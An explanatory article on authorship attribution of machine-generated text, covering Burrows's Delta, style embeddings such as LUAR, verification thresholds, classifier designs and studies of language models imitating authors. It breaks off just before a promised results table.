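# Authorship attribution of machine-generated text: testing whether generated writing matches a target author or news outlet

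## Attributing a text to its author, and what changes when a machine wrote it

Authorship attribution is the study of who wrote a text, using evidence from the text itself. It relies on stylometry, the measurement of features of writing style such as word frequency and sentence length. Literary scholars apply it to anonymous plays and novels, and forensic linguists apply it to forged messages and fake reviews. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can imitate a particular novelist, blogger or news agency when asked, and in the last few years researchers have also used attribution methods to measure how close the imitation is.

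### Why small words identify a writer

The classic case is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays published in 1787 and 1788 under the name "Publius" to argue for ratifying the United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote them, but Hamilton and Madison left conflicting accounts of who wrote which. Average sentence length did not distinguish the two men. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared the frequencies of function words (articles, prepositions and conjunctions) and concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed essays. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) recounts that the evidence was weaker for Nos. 55 and 56, which contain few of the words that separate the two writers. The paper's own re-analysis also pointed to Madison, and in it a small statistical model of function-word counts classified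 the essays of known authorship better than general-purpose text representations from large language models did.

Savoy (2026), in *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, explains that function words help identify an author because they carry little meaning and writers use them without thinking. They are also common whatever the subject, so even a fairly short text contains enough of them to count. Names and nouns are less help. The word "Oliver" appears throughout *Oliver Twist*, for example, which helps identify the book but not Dickens's style. Writers also have habits of punctuation and sentence structure, such as using a semicolon where another writer would start a new sentence. The survey by Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, also lists parts of speech, vocabulary richness and text layout as usable features.

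The frequency of a single word is not enough to identify an author, because it can vary between books by the same person. In Savoy's counts for two Dickens novels, "the" accounts for about 6.3% of the words in *Oliver Twist* and 4.7% in *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, while "I" is nearly twice as frequent in *Edwin Drood*. Both differences are statistically significant by a wide margin, so a researcher who relied on either word would conclude that two people wrote the novels. Successful methods combine dozens or hundreds of small differences.

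### Attribution, verification and their scores

Attribution, in the narrow sense used from here on, means choosing the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates. Verification means deciding whether two texts, or a text and a set of known writings, have the same author. A candidate list is closed if the true author is certainly on it and open if the author may be someone else. A method for closed lists always names a candidate, so it names the wrong one when the true author is not on the list.

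It is now possible to attribute a text without a list of candidate authors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference and asked who wrote each one. With no candidates, writing samples or web access, the model named the right reviewer for 55% of them. This depends on the person's writing having been in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 named the right author for fewer than 2% of published stories and reviews by people whose names another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not recognise.

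Any two texts are alike to some degree, so in verification the researcher has to decide how alike is enough. To test whether one person wrote both the Gospel of Luke and the Acts of the Apostles, Savoy used a group of "impostors", texts by other writers of the period. His program compares two passages using a random half of the features and checks whether they resemble each other more than they resemble the nearest impostors. It repeats this 1,000 times with a new random half each time, and attributes the passages to one author if they pass this check, on average, in more than 80% of the rounds. Luke and Acts met this threshold. A fixed cut-off is simpler. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, represented product reviews as style embeddings, vectors that a neural network computes so that texts by one author lie close together.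 They then looked for the distance that best separated pairs of reviews by one person from pairs by two different people.

The most common score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 20% with five equally likely candidates and 2% with 50. Some studies count an answer as right if the author is among the classifier's top five choices, which raises chance for 50 candidates to 10%. High accuracy can also be misleading in yes-or-no tests, because a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time if nine texts in ten come from other people.

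AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids both the trap and the choice of a cut-off. It is the probability that a test scores a random same-author pair as more alike than a random different-author pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three same-author pairs lie at distances 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and three different-author pairs at 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. The same-author pair is closer in eight of the nine possible comparisons (0.30 against 0.25 is the exception), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The best of the six embeddings that Gupta and Ishihara compared reached 0.96 on reviews of about 700 words. Even at that level, some same-author pairs lie further apart than some different-author pairs, so a verdict on a single text can still be wrong.

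### Burrows's Delta

The simplest method that works well is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. Burrows started from the 150 most frequent words in a collection of texts, according to *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016), a study of an anonymous Spanish novel; Savoy gives 50 to 500 as the usual range. For each word the method takes its relative frequency in a text, subtracts the average frequency across the collection and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the frequency varies from text to text:

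z = (frequency in the text − average frequency) / standard deviation

This z-score puts rare and common words on one scale. Delta is then the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of the disputed text Q and those of a candidate A, over all m words:

Δ(Q, A) = (1/m) × Σ |z(Q) − z(A)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author. Here is an example with three words and invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets:

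| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 55 (−0.5) | 50 (−1.0) | 54 (−0.6) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 35 (+1.0) | 34 (+0.8) | 27 (−0.6) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (+1.5) | 6 (+1.0) | 4.5 (−0.5) |

For Author A the differences are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.40. For Author B they are 0.1, 1.6 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.23. The method picks A, although B is the closer match on "the". "But" counts most against B, even though the raw gap is only two occurrences per 1,000 words, because most writers in this imaginary collection use "but" at nearly the same rate.

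Delta only ranks candidates. Its values have no upper limit and change with the number of words, so no particular value means "same author". Savoy warns that attribution becomes unreliable when texts are clearly shorter than 5,000 words, and that the texts should share a genre and a period. Shared passages can also distort the ranking. When Savoy tested Luke's Gospel, the nearest match was Matthew's at all eleven settings, because the two gospels share many passages. Once he removed Matthew and Mark from the collection, the nearest match was Acts.

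Researchers still use the method regularly. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) applies it after dropping pronouns and words that occur in too few of the texts, because both tend to reflect the story more than the writer. In *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) tried new distance formulas on English, German, French and Russian literature, and one of them consistently equalled or beat the original.

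### How a language model imitates someone

The two main ways to make a model write like a given person are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and gives it an instruction, usually with samples of the person's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), for example, supplied five samples and a summary of what the new text should say. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights further on the person's texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), each training example gives the model a description of a passage's content and an instruction to write it in the named author's style, and the target output is the passage the author really wrote. Ordinary users and fraudsters are likely to try prompting. Fine-tuning takes more effort but is not expensive. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon,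 2025) trained models on novelists' complete works at a median cost of $81 per author, including the cost of generating a novel's length of text.

In *Are You Robert or RoBERTa?* (ICWSM 2022), Jones, Nurse and Li tested whether attribution software would assign generated posts to the person they imitate, which they believed no one had done before. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on between 50 and 250 posts by each of 100 bloggers and 100 Twitter users. Then they trained classifiers on genuine posts by five people at a time and tested them on the imitations. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses an author's texts or credits the author with someone else's. The best classifier scored 0.86 on genuine blog posts and above 0.8 on generated ones, but tweets were harder to imitate.

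In the same study, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 0.75 on genuine blog posts but only about 0.4 on the imitations, so the same texts can succeed or fail depending on who or what judges them. Scores also dropped when the classifiers were trained on posts that GPT-2 had never seen. The best classifier fell to 0.77 on generated blog posts, and one of the weaker ones fell to 0.53 on tweets. Part of the apparent likeness had come from training GPT-2 and the classifiers on the same posts.

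Gupta and Ishihara have since tested six models, including the far stronger Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their results are not directly comparable with those of 2022, because they used prompting alone and replaced the choice among five people with a verification cut-off. A text can miss that cut-off even when the target author, the person whose style the model was imitating, is the nearest candidate.

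### Three questions about a generated text

A good attribution method finds the true author of a disputed essay. The true source of a generated text is a model, which is not on the list of human candidates. A classifier that assigns the text to the target author is therefore wrong, but its error is evidence that the imitation worked. That evidence may be weak, because a classifier limited to a closed list can choose the target author simply because the other candidates fit even worse.

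Matching a target author is also separate from reading as human. Jones and colleagues noted that a classifier built to detect machine text could still catch posts that had fooled their attribution software. Even when a text is plainly machine-made, the model that wrote it may be unknown. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for the model family, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, "model authorship attribution". This search depends on model signatures, which are regularities of wording that persist whatever style a user asks for.

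A text can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, imitate 50 journalists, using five sample articles from each. The attribution classifier ranked the right journalist in its top five for 86.6% of the generated articles, compared with 94.9% for genuine articles and 10% by chance. The verification model classified 95.3% of the generated articles as having the same author as the original article. Yet GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, labeled only 0.08% of them as human-written.

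The two high figures overstate the quality of the imitation. When GPT-4o received only a summary of the article and no writing samples, the top-five figure was still 83.9%. Each journalist covers particular subjects, and the classifier had evidently learned the subjects along with the style. The verification model compared each generated article with the article whose summary was in the prompt, so the two covered the same story. The low figure may partly reflect GPTZero being especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models. Under the same conditions, it classified 20.5% of the articles from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as human.

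The method of imitation can also affect whether a detector flags the text. Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 97% of the literary excerpts that Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained by prompting but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Text that passes for human may still not match a particular author's writing. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, a classifier that sorted reviews by source often mistook Gemini 3 Pro's for human work, but only about a third of that model's reviews were similar enough to the target author's to count as the same person's writing.

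## How style embeddings are trained and compared

A style embedding is a vector that a neural network computes from a text, without the list of frequent words that Burrows's Delta uses. Researchers train the network on a very large number of texts labeled by author until it produces similar vectors for texts by the same person. The numbers in a vector have no labels, so a researcher cannot look up, for example, which one represents semicolon use. But the network also works on authors who were not in its training data, so anyone can download it and apply it to a new novelist or blogger.

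The main example here is LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. They trained versions of it on Amazon reviews, fan fiction and comments by a million Reddit users. Usernames served as author labels, so nobody had to label the texts by hand.

### From several texts to one vector

LUAR starts from SBERT, a language model whose earlier training had taught it to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Rivera Soto and colleagues retrained all of its weights on authorship. In training, the input is a collection of between 1 and 16 texts by one person, and the network processes it in these steps:

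1. The program cuts a random excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each text.
2. SBERT turns each excerpt into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. A self-attention layer adjusts each excerpt's vector in light of the others.
4. Max pooling merges the vectors by keeping, at each of the 768 positions, the largest value in any excerpt.
5. A last layer reduces the result to 512 numbers.

With max pooling, a habit that appears in only one excerpt can still affect the final vector, whereas an average would dilute it. The number of texts varies during training so that the network can handle collections of different sizes. A long document counts as a collection of paragraphs.

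Combining several texts into one vector greatly improves results. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Sawant (2026) tested LUAR on blogs and found an AUC of 0.76 for single posts and 0.96 for vectors that each combined five posts.

A single vector still loses information. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023), a survey with updates to September 2026, describes an experiment by Kulumba and colleagues on two models with the same starting network, training data and loss. One model averaged each text into a single vector before comparing. The other compared the texts patch by patch and then combined the results. The first ranked a correct match among its top 20 results about 12% of the time, and the second did so about 50% of the time. Single vectors remain popular partly because they need little computation, since the network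 processes each text once and every later comparison is simple arithmetic.

### Comparing two vectors

That arithmetic is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors a and b:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose that an embedding had three numbers instead of 512 and gave these vectors:

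- a text by the target author: (2, 3, 6)
- generated text X: (2, 6, 3)
- generated text Y: (6, 3, 2)

All three vectors have length 7, because 4 + 9 + 36 = 49. The dot product of the author's text with X is 2×2 + 3×6 + 6×3 = 40, so the cosine is 40/49, or 0.816, and the distance is 1 − 0.816 = 0.184. With Y, the dot product is 2×6 + 3×3 + 6×2 = 33, so the cosine is 0.673 and the distance is 0.327. X is therefore closer to the author's text. Doubling every number in X would not change its cosine or distance, because both depend only on the vectors' directions.

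Some papers report cosine similarity, which is the cosine itself. A high similarity is the same thing as a small distance.

### The contrastive loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. A contrastive loss is small when texts by the same author are more alike than texts by different authors. For LUAR, each training step uses a batch of 256 collections, two from each of 128 random authors. Every collection q then has one partner p by the same author and 254 negatives n, the collections by everyone else. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, write the loss for this one-partner case in a form equivalent to:

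loss(q) = −log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, p)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, n)/τ) ) ]

The term s(q, p) is the similarity of the two collections by one author, which in LUAR is their cosine. The sum Σ runs over all the negatives. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability of picking the right partner out of the 255 other collections. Taking −log gives a loss that is near 0 when the fraction is near 1 and grows as the fraction shrinks. Training can lower the loss by making q and p more similar or by making q and the negatives less similar. The program averages the loss over the batch, changes the network's weights slightly to reduce it, and goes on to the next batch.

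The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. LUAR's is 0.01, so the formula multiplies every similarity by 100 before taking the exponential. Take a same-author similarity of 0.80 and, for simplicity, only one negative:

| Similarity to the negative | Fraction | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.82 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The network learns almost entirely from "hard negatives", texts by other people that it currently places close to q. LUAR samples its batches at random, so hard negatives end up in the same batch as q only by chance. Agarwal and colleagues consider this one of LUAR's shortcomings and deliberately group similar texts into the same batch.

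### What the alternatives change

Nothing in the loss refers to style. If one person writes mostly about chess, chess vocabulary lowers the loss just as well as a punctuation habit does. LUAR relies on varied training data to limit this reliance on topic. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) explains that, with a diverse set of authors, features that stay constant across a person's writing, chiefly style, should be more useful than features that change over time, such as topic. The paper adds that completely separating style from topic may not be possible.

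How well a style embedding works depends heavily on its training data. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured how often a text's eight nearest neighbors included other texts by the same author. On Amazon reviews, the model trained on Reddit succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 83% for the model trained on Amazon. The gap was much larger on Reddit, where the Amazon model succeeded 24% of the time and the Reddit model 66%. The researchers attribute Reddit's advantage as training data to its wider range of topics and larger number of authors.

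Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, control for topic through the choice of negatives. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor text, another text by the same person, and a text by someone else from the same Reddit conversation as the anchor. Since the anchor and the negative are usually about the same thing, topic is little help in telling them apart. The team used 210,000 such triplets and a triplet loss:

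loss = max(0, d(anchor, same author) − d(anchor, other author) + margin)

Here d is a distance. The loss is zero when the other author's text is further from the anchor than the same author's text by at least the margin (0.5 in the main results). Unlike LUAR's loss, it uses one negative at a time.

When Wegmann and colleagues grouped texts by their vectors, the groups differed in visible writing habits. In one group, 97% of the texts had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others. Another group consisted mostly of texts with curly rather than straight apostrophes. Software can also produce these differences, so the measured distance between texts may change if a language model or word processor changes the apostrophes.

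Agarwal and colleagues instead select which same-author pairs to train on. For each author in their training data, they pair the two documents that differ most in meaning, and they drop the author if even those two are too similar. The network then has to match the documents on something other than subject matter.

Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) created their own training examples for *StyleDistance* without author labels. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of sentences with nearly the same content, one with a given style feature and the other with less of it or none. They used 40 features, such as contractions, long words, emojis and the active voice, with 100 pairs for each. In one triplet, the anchor is an active sentence about a leather handbag, the matching text is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the negative is the handbag sentence in the passive. The model therefore can't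 identify the match by content and has to use the voice of the verb. The main version of StyleDistance is trained on an equal mix of these triplets and those of Wegmann and colleagues.

This controls content well, but a person's style goes beyond 40 sentence-level features. On four older sets of verification problems, StyleDistance had an average AUC of 0.64, which was better than the 0.56 of Wegmann's embedding but far from reliable.

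STAR, introduced in *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (Huertas-Tato, Martín and Camacho, 2023), is closer to LUAR and relies on the scale and variety of its training. It was trained on 4.5 million texts by about 73,000 authors, drawn from Twitter, Reddit, blogs and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books. Each training step uses 16,384 texts, so STAR compares each text with thousands of texts by other authors at once. It reads up to 512 tokens of a text, compared with 32 per excerpt in LUAR's training, and short tweets are joined to fill that space.

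Huertas-Tato and colleagues tested STAR on 1,616 Reddit users who were not in the training data. With one known text per user, it attributed 21% of unknown texts to the right person. With eight, it attributed 80% correctly, compared with 5% for Wegmann's embedding. The comparison favors STAR somewhat, because its training data included other posts from the same Reddit collection.

Controlling for topic seems to make style embeddings worse at finding an author's other texts. On *STEB* (2026), a benchmark of style embeddings, LUAR ranked first at this task but scored low on independence from content, according to Wang. An embedding trained with same-conversation negatives scored higher on independence but much lower at finding authors, and no model did well on both.

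### Setting the threshold

Cosine distance, like Delta, has no built-in cut-off for "same author", so a researcher has to find one using pairs of texts whose authorship is known. Gupta and Ishihara did this for six embeddings, using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. They paired two random reviews by each person to get 2,144 same-author pairs, and drew as many different-author pairs. They then computed the distances, found the AUC and the threshold that best separated the two kinds of pair, and repeated the procedure ten times with new random pairs.

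In this collection nobody has two reviews in the same product category. Every same-author pair therefore covers two kinds of product, and a shared category cannot explain why the two reviews are close. The averages over the ten rounds were:

| Embedding | AUC | Mean distance, same author | Mean distance, different authors | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-MUD | 0.961 | 0.197 | 0.371 | 0.265 |
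| LUAR-CRUD | 0.955 | 0.148 | 0.282 | 0.200 |
| STAR | 0.936 | 0.138 | 0.293 | 0.196 |
| LUAR-MUD, adapted | 0.890 | 0.330 | 0.478 | 0.396 |
| LUAR-CRUD, adapted | 0.890 | 0.333 | 0.482 | 0.400 |
| Wegmann's embedding | 0.876 | 0.078 | 0.330 | 0.121 |

LUAR has versions trained on two sets of Reddit comments, MUD and CRUD, and versions adapted for the Sentence-Transformers library. The choice between the two Reddit sets hardly mattered, but the adapted versions did clearly worse than the originals. Reports of "LUAR distances" should therefore include the version used.

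The thresholds for deciding whether two texts have the same author range from 0.121 to 0.400, depending on the embedding, so a distance can only be interpreted if the embedding is known. For example, a distance of 0.2 counts as "same author" with LUAR-MUD but as "different authors" with Wegmann's embedding.

Wegmann's embedding has the widest gap between its two means but the lowest AUC, because its distances vary so much from pair to pair that the two groups overlap. Gupta and Ishihara also report Cohen's d, the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation of the distances. It is 2.46 for LUAR-MUD and 1.26 for Wegmann's embedding, which implies standard deviations of roughly 0.07 and 0.20. The low rank does not show that Wegmann's embedding measures style badly in general, since it was trained on Reddit posts and these reviews are a different kind of text.

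To decide whether two texts share an author, *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) sets LUAR's threshold at the median distance between pairs in its training data. This is simple, but it puts half of those pairs on each side, so it makes sense only if about half of them are by the same author. Huertas-Tato and colleagues instead train a small extra network that takes the two vectors, their difference and their product, and outputs a yes or no directly.

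### What one verdict is worth

Even with LUAR-MUD, the two sets of distances overlap, so some verdicts will be wrong. Cohen's d gives a rough estimate of how many. If both sets formed bell curves of equal width, a Cohen's d of 2.46 would leave about 11% of each set on the wrong side of a cut-off halfway between the means.

The reliability of a "same author" verdict also depends on what share of the tested texts the author wrote. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 anonymous reviews, and the suspect wrote ten of them. At an error rate of 11%, the test accepts about nine of those ten and about 109 of the other 990. Only about 8% of the accepted reviews (9 of 118) are the suspect's.

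The distance between two texts is more informative than the verdict alone. With LUAR-MUD, distances of 0.15 and 0.26 both fall below the threshold, but 0.15 is smaller than the average for same-author pairs, while 0.26 is in the range where same-author and different-author pairs overlap.

A researcher judges an imitation by computing the distance between the generated text and the target author's texts and comparing it with the same threshold. Gupta and Ishihara count an imitation as successful if the distance is below 0.265, which most of the models they tested almost never achieved. Success means only that the generated text is about as close to the author's texts as two texts by one person usually are to each other.

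This standard is lenient for some authors. Gupta and Ishihara chose as targets the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most consistent. Two reviews by the same person in this group were 0.131 apart on average, about half the threshold. A generated review 0.25 away from an author's reviews would pass, although it is nearly twice as far from them as they typically are from each other.

A result is more informative when reported with a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the score of the target author's own unseen texts, and the floor is the score of texts without the author's style, such as those by other people. For LUAR on blogs, Sawant reports an average similarity of 0.756 for the same author (the ceiling) and 0.626 for different authors (the floor). The generated texts in Sawant's study scored below the floor on average, which a "different author" verdict alone would not show.

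### Why a threshold may not carry over

Reference values also vary between studies. Sawant's blog figures, expressed as distances, average 0.244 for the same author and 0.374 for different authors. The different-author average is almost the same as for Amazon reviews, but the same-author average is well above the 0.197 that Gupta and Ishihara found. The review threshold of 0.265 is only just above the same-author average for blogs, so it would probably reject many genuine matches. A cut-off midway between the two blog averages would be about 0.31. Genre is not the only possible cause of the difference, because the two studies may have used different versions of LUAR, and Sawant combined five posts per vector. All of these choices can change the threshold.

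Ma, Le and colleagues (2025), in *CROSSNEWS*, offer a more direct test, using news articles and tweets by the same 500 journalists. They trained LUAR further on one kind of pair, chose the threshold that was most accurate on a validation set, and tested the model on other kinds. When trained on article pairs, it was right for 73.7% of article pairs, 61.1% of tweet pairs and 59.8% of article-tweet pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

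If half of the test pairs were by the same author, the paper's F1 scores imply that this version wrongly accepted about 16% of different-author pairs of articles and about 54% of different-author pairs of tweets. Accepting so many pairs of tweets fits a misplaced cut-off, and the one that suited articles was far too lenient for tweets. Training the network only on articles also contributed to the errors.

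Genre affects the distance between style embeddings because each genre has its own conventions. Two tweets by different people can have similar embeddings because both use sentence fragments, abbreviations and a casual tone. An article and a tweet by the same journalist can have embeddings that are far apart because the article follows news conventions instead.

A short text is a poor sample of a person's writing habits. Someone who averages one semicolon every 200 words may use none in a tweet and two in a paragraph. The vectors of short texts by the same author therefore tend to lie further apart. In a German verification benchmark that Wang describes, F1 rose from about 0.78 for texts of 25 words to nearly 1 for texts of 900. Shortened long texts are not a substitute for tweets, which also vary much less in sentence length than ordinary web prose.

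The safest course is to set the threshold on human texts that match the generated ones in genre and length, and to combine the same number of texts into each vector. Gupta and Ishihara asked the models for reviews of 600 to 900 words. Some came out longer, so they trimmed all the generated reviews to about the length of the human ones before measuring distances.

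## How author classifiers are built and applied to generated text

An author classifier is a program that learns from texts of known authorship and assigns new texts to authors. Researchers need one to identify an author because the distance between two style embeddings measures only how alike two texts are. The four common designs differ in accuracy, in the work needed to add a candidate author, and in whether they allow "none of these" as an answer, which matters a great deal when a language model wrote the text.

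### One classifier over all candidates

The most common design is a single classifier that covers all the candidate authors. The program turns each text into numbers, for example by counting character n-grams, which are overlapping sequences of n characters. The word "where" contains the 3-grams "whe", "her" and "ere". N-grams capture word endings, punctuation and short function words without grammatical analysis. In training, the program finds a weight for each pair of n-gram and author. To classify a new text, it computes a score for each author by multiplying the n-gram counts by that author's weights and adding up the results. It then outputs the author with the highest score.

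In the neural version, a language model such as BERT (a Google model from 2018) replaces the counting, and a last layer produces the scores. The softmax formula then turns the scores s into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(author a) = exp(s_a) / Σ exp(s_b)

The sum runs over all candidates b. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, trained such a classifier on sentences by Dickens, Austen, Twain, Alcott and Melville. It identified the right novelist for 87% of the test sentences, compared with 20% for guessing. This accuracy is high for single sentences, though a character's name can reveal the novelist. The team then used the classifier to judge sentences from a language model they had fine-tuned on the same five novelists.

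N-gram classifiers sometimes outperform neural ones. Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton (2022), in *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification*, compared an n-gram classifier with a BERT classifier on seven collections. Average macro-accuracy, which counts every author equally however much they wrote, was 76.5% for the n-gram classifier and 66.7% for BERT. As a rough guide, n-grams were better with fewer than 50,000 words per author and BERT with more than 100,000. Many bloggers and journalists whom someone might want to imitate fall below 50,000 words.

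### A yes-or-no classifier for each author

The second design gives every author a separate classifier. The researcher labels the author's texts "yes" and other people's texts "no", and the program learns a single score s, which it converts into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Each classifier outputs "yes" if the probability exceeds a cut-off, often 0.5. With 20 candidates there are 20 separate outputs, so a text may get a "yes" from two classifiers, or from none. A researcher who needs one name can take the candidate with the highest score, and some software for choosing among several candidates works this way internally.

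Adding a candidate author requires training only one new classifier, although the existing classifiers were trained without that author's texts among their "no" examples. The results depend heavily on how many "no" examples there are and who wrote them.

An older method, unmasking, also trains a classifier for each candidate, but measures how quickly its accuracy falls as useful features are removed. As Tyo and colleagues describe it, the method trains the classifier to tell the disputed text from the candidate's known writing, deletes the few features that helped most, and trains it again. Accuracy falls quickly if one person wrote both, because only a few features differ, and slowly if two people did, because many differences remain.

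### Nearest neighbor in an embedding space

With style embeddings, a researcher can attribute a text without training a classifier on the candidate authors. The researcher runs several known texts by each candidate through an embedding network and averages the resulting vectors into a profile. The researcher then embeds the new text and attributes it to the candidate with the nearest profile. Tyo and colleagues used ten randomly chosen texts per profile and measured straight-line distance. A variant keeps the vectors separate and takes a vote among the k known texts nearest to the new one. Adding an author requires a few of that author's texts but no retraining.

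Lookup is less accurate than a classifier trained directly on the candidates. Tyo and colleagues trained a BERT network to compare pairs of texts, and it averaged 59.9% on five collections when they used it for lookup. The BERT classifier trained on the candidates averaged 76.8%. The lookup network did poorly even though its training included texts by the same candidates.

Comparing pairs of texts is easier than picking one author out of 50. On blog posts, an earlier version of the lookup network scored same-author pairs above different-author pairs 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.92), but it attributed only 67% of posts to the right author. To attribute a post correctly, the network must rank the true author above all 49 others, so one similar author is enough to cause a mistake. Training on hard negatives barely changed the AUC (0.923 to 0.928) but raised attribution accuracy from 67% to 72%.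 A good verification score is therefore weak evidence that an embedding can pick an author from a long list.

### One language model per author

The fourth design relies on prediction. A language model gives a probability for each next token, given the tokens before it. The researcher trains one model on each candidate's writing and runs the disputed text through all of them. For each model m, the program computes the cross-entropy, which is the average surprise per token:

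H(m, X) = −(1/t) × Σ log p_m(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Here X is a text of t tokens, and p_m is the probability that model m gave to the actual next token. The classifier attributes the text to the author whose model has the lowest cross-entropy, H. Many papers instead report perplexity, exp(H), which gives the same ranking.

Suppose a text has four tokens. Author A's model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and author B's gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is 1.38 for A and 1.78 for B, so the text is attributed to A, whose cross-entropy is lower, although B's model predicted the third token better.

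An early version, from 2020, used one shared language model with a separate output layer for each author. It was the least accurate attribution method in the comparison by Tyo and colleagues. On articles by 50 Reuters journalists, its accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 76.7% for the n-gram classifier. It was also too slow to train on four of the seven collections.

Training a complete model for each author worked much better. In *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each candidate's texts. This method correctly attributed 83.6% of posts by 50 bloggers, compared with 75.0% for BERT. On the Reuters articles it reached 74.9%, slightly below the n-gram classifier. Accuracy for individual journalists ranged from 100% for several to 14% for one. A classifier that misattributes most of a journalist's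 own articles can't judge an imitation of that journalist, even if its average accuracy is high.

The method also shows which words favored which candidate, because every token has its own probability under every model. *ALMs* (2024), the first version of the work, gives the example of "baseball", which is little evidence of authorship in an article about baseball but, in an article about something else, may point to a writer who likes baseball metaphors. A table of word frequencies misses this difference. Huang, Murakami and Grieve found that content words, especially nouns, carried more information about the author than function words, contrary to a long-held view in stylometry. Some of that information may be about topic, since the 2024 version acknowledges that topical patterns in the collections may have raised the scores.

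In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (October 2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch for each of eight authors: Austen, Baum, Dickens, Fitzgerald, Melville, Thompson, Twain and Wells. They trained each model on 643,041 tokens sampled from all but one of the author's books, and stopped when the loss fell to 3.0 so that every model fitted its own author about equally well. They repeated this ten times with different random samples, and each held-out book always had the lowest cross-entropy under its own author's model.

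This test was easier than attributing a blog post because there were only eight candidates and each decision was based on a whole book. But it included a difficult pair, L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson. Baum created the Oz series and Thompson continued it, so their books share a setting and characters. The models separated the two and attributed the fifteenth Oz book to Thompson, as scholars now do, although it originally appeared under Baum's name.

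Stropkay and colleagues also retrained the models on altered texts. The models reliably distinguished six of the eight authors from content words alone, five from function words alone, and three from parts of speech alone. The perfect score therefore depended on vocabulary and subject matter as well as grammar.

### EDITORS: removing part of the content

Subject matter is also the concern of Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*. Their method, EDITORS, is a single classifier over all candidates, made from a large language model that reads a passage and outputs the author's name. To make the model rely less on content, the team goes through these steps:

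1. GPT-4o mini rewrites each training passage as a list of plain facts, which keeps names and events but drops the author's phrasing.
2. The team trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the main model, to predict these facts. The adapter's weights indicate which directions in the model's activations (its internal vectors) carry content.
3. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, picks out the k strongest directions. They form the columns of a matrix V.
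4. At selected points in the model, the program removes the part of each activation x that lies along those directions: x′ = x − V Vᵀ x.
5. With this removal in place, the team trains a second adapter to name the author of the original passages.

In two dimensions, let the content direction be v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation x = (5, 0). The part of x along v has length 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the program subtracts 3v = (1.8, 2.4). This leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component in the content direction.

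The team tested the method on Reuters articles, blog posts and passages from books by 30 authors. The table shows the percentage of texts attributed correctly, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the main model:

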